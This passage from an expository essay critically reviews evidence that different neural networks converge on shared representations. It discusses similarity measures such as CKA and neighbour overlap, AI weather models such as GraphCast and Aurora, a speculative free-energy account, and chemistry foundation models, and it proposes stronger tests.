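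Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs many times and recomputing the score each time. They find the score τ that shuffled pairings exceed only about 5% of the time, then replace the observed score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

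That conclusion may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA with language model size kept its sign, so they consider it an open question whether models converge on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global.

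Neighbour overlap falls when researchers test on more inputs. One team took this as a sign that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so networks have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger test.

### Agreement between weather models

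Most of this dispute concerns images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says the question is largely unexplored for models that predict how actions change a state. Weather models also predict changes of state, though without actions. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of them represent the atmosphere in similar ways. Their slides of the same title give preliminary figures.

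They first compared errors in five-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. Some dates are harder to forecast than others, and the AI models' global errors seemed to correlate more closely with each other than with those of physics-based models.

The training loss could explain this agreement without any shared physics. Two networks that both forecast the average of the possible outcomes would have the same error on every date, however they arrived at that average. A single physics-based simulation adds variation of its own, so its error would follow theirs less closely.

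Their second comparison used latent states after the last processing block, at single locations in January 2020. They scored agreement with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only near neighbours. Versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 against each other. GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.5 at a wintry mid-latitude point and about 0.8 at one near the equator. Vision and language models typically score between 0.06 and 0.22.

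These are high scores for networks as different as GraphCast and Aurora, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model. At one location within one month, any state's nearest neighbours are likely to include the weather six hours earlier, even in the raw data. Near the equator, where the weather often changes little from day to day, the daily cycle may also stand out, and both models receive the time of day. The choice of the last block matters too, because by then both latent states must contain a forecast of the same weather.

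### Latent variables as particles

Craig and colleagues also propose an explanation of what the models share, which is much more speculative than the measurements. They treat the latent state at each mesh point as the position of a particle. In GraphCast, this particle moves in a space of 512 dimensions. Each processing block moves every particle n a little, depending on where the others are:

Xₙ ← Xₙ + v(X₁, …, X_N).

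With many small steps, this approximates continuous motion, with network depth as the time variable. This variable does not represent time in the weather. The particles' final positions encode the forecast for six hours ahead.

The hypothesis is that the particles move downhill on a learned quantity F, which Craig and colleagues call a free energy:

F = ∫∫ W(X,X′) dα dα′ + ∫ V(X) dα + ∫ α log α dX.

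Here α describes how the particles are distributed. W is an energy for each pair of particles, V is an energy for each particle alone, and the last term is lowest when the particles are spread out. For example, suppose there is one particle with F = X²/2, and each block moves it downhill by a fifth of the slope. Starting from 10, it goes to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. The steps shrink as it approaches the minimum.

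The networks' design fairly directly supports describing blocks as small movements, but the claim that these movements go downhill rests on the idea that training favours a direct path from input to forecast, a step marked "not rigorous!" in the slides. Craig and colleagues cite as support the fact that the models correct large scales before small ones, but the concentration of atmospheric variation at large scales explains that order more simply.

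Researchers could test for F directly in GraphCast. If F exists and distance in the latent space is ordinary Euclidean distance, nudging coordinate a must change the motion of coordinate b exactly as much as nudging b changes the motion of a, because both effects equal the same second derivative of F. A large asymmetry would refute this form of the hypothesis. An F fitted to some forecasts should also decrease from block to block in new ones.

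The steps should also shrink, but the existing evidence is mixed. Beylich and colleagues found that corrections to the decoded forecast generally shrank with depth in GraphCast. In Aurora they grew again at the start of each stage, where the model changes resolution, and in ArchesWeather they rose sharply in the last four blocks. These results don't refute the hypothesis, because decoded weather is not the particles' position and a change of resolution interrupts their motion. But the hypothesis could fit almost any network if its defenders are free to choose a new F for every block or redefine distance.

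### Models of molecules and materials

Stronger evidence on convergence comes from chemistry, where models receive very different kinds of input. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take text strings describing how atoms connect.

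On small molecules, models that take strings and models that take atomic positions agreed more than the best pairs of vision and language models. But these molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string largely determines where the atoms are, and the two inputs are less independent than they look.

Among materials models, those that predicted energy more accurately also had representations that agreed more with those of the most accurate model. MACE-OFF, a small-molecule model, was an exception. It predicted energies well, but its representations agreed only weakly with those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that generalises poorly, and it did worse than the best small-molecule model on a broader benchmark. Even so, it was accurate on the molecules tested without learning the common representation.

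They then compared materials like those in most of the position-based models' training data with molecules unlike them:

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Varies between models | Poor for almost all models |
| Information in the latent states | Similar in strong models, different in weak ones | Nearly the same in almost all models |
| Agreement on near neighbours | Higher | Lower |
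| Agreement on overall arrangement | Lower | Higher |
| Models resemble each other most if they share | Training data | Architecture |

The results for unfamiliar molecules are the clearest evidence that agreement between models need not reflect knowledge of reality. By the global measure, the models agreed more where their predictions were worse. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the latent states collapse onto a shared representation that lacks important chemical information. One possible reason is that the researchers averaged each model's latent state over all the atoms in a molecule. This average could preserve the mix of elements even if a model had learned nothing about how the atoms were arranged.

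For familiar materials, an eSEN model and an EqV2 model trained on the same dataset agreed more closely than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. Agreement between models with different architectures could therefore still come from shared training data.

### Common data and common errors

GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather all learned from ERA5, whose values partly come from a physics-based model. They also receive two recent states with many of the same variables, and they are trained to keep the average error low. Any of these could make their latent states similar.

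Separately trained models can also share the same error. Garg and colleagues compared ten AI weather models with diverse architectures and found that all those trained on squared error lost energy at small scales. Their forecasts would therefore agree in being smoother than real weather. Similarly, none of the six AI models that Selz and Craig tested had a realistic butterfly effect.

Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, cannot rule out these explanations. It tests whether two latent states are related at all, and two networks that copied today's weather would pass. More useful baselines are the agreement of each trained network with the raw weather data and the agreement of untrained networks with each other. Suppose GraphCast and Aurora scored 0.8 against each other. If they also scored 0.75 against the raw data, training would have added little to their agreement, but if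 they scored only 0.2, they would have transformed the data in a similar way. Gröger and colleagues also cite a method that uses regression to remove the effect of shared inputs from CKA.

A stronger test would compare all the networks on the same weather states while varying their design, loss and training data one at a time. Records from Earth cannot separate the effects of physical laws from those of the usual weather, but researchers could do so by simulating planets with two rotation rates and two arrangements of continents, then training several network designs on each of the four combinations. Changing the continents alters the usual weather but not the equations of motion, while changing the rotation rate alters the Coriolis force. If the latent states reflect the dynamics, networks trained on planets with the same rotation rate should agree more than networks trained on planets with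 the same continents. If they mostly reflect the usual weather patterns, networks that share continents could agree more.

The researchers could then check whether the networks can use each other's latent states. Huh and colleagues describe model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map. If a stitched network forecast accurately for a planet with a third rotation rate, that would be much better evidence of shared physics than a high CKA score.
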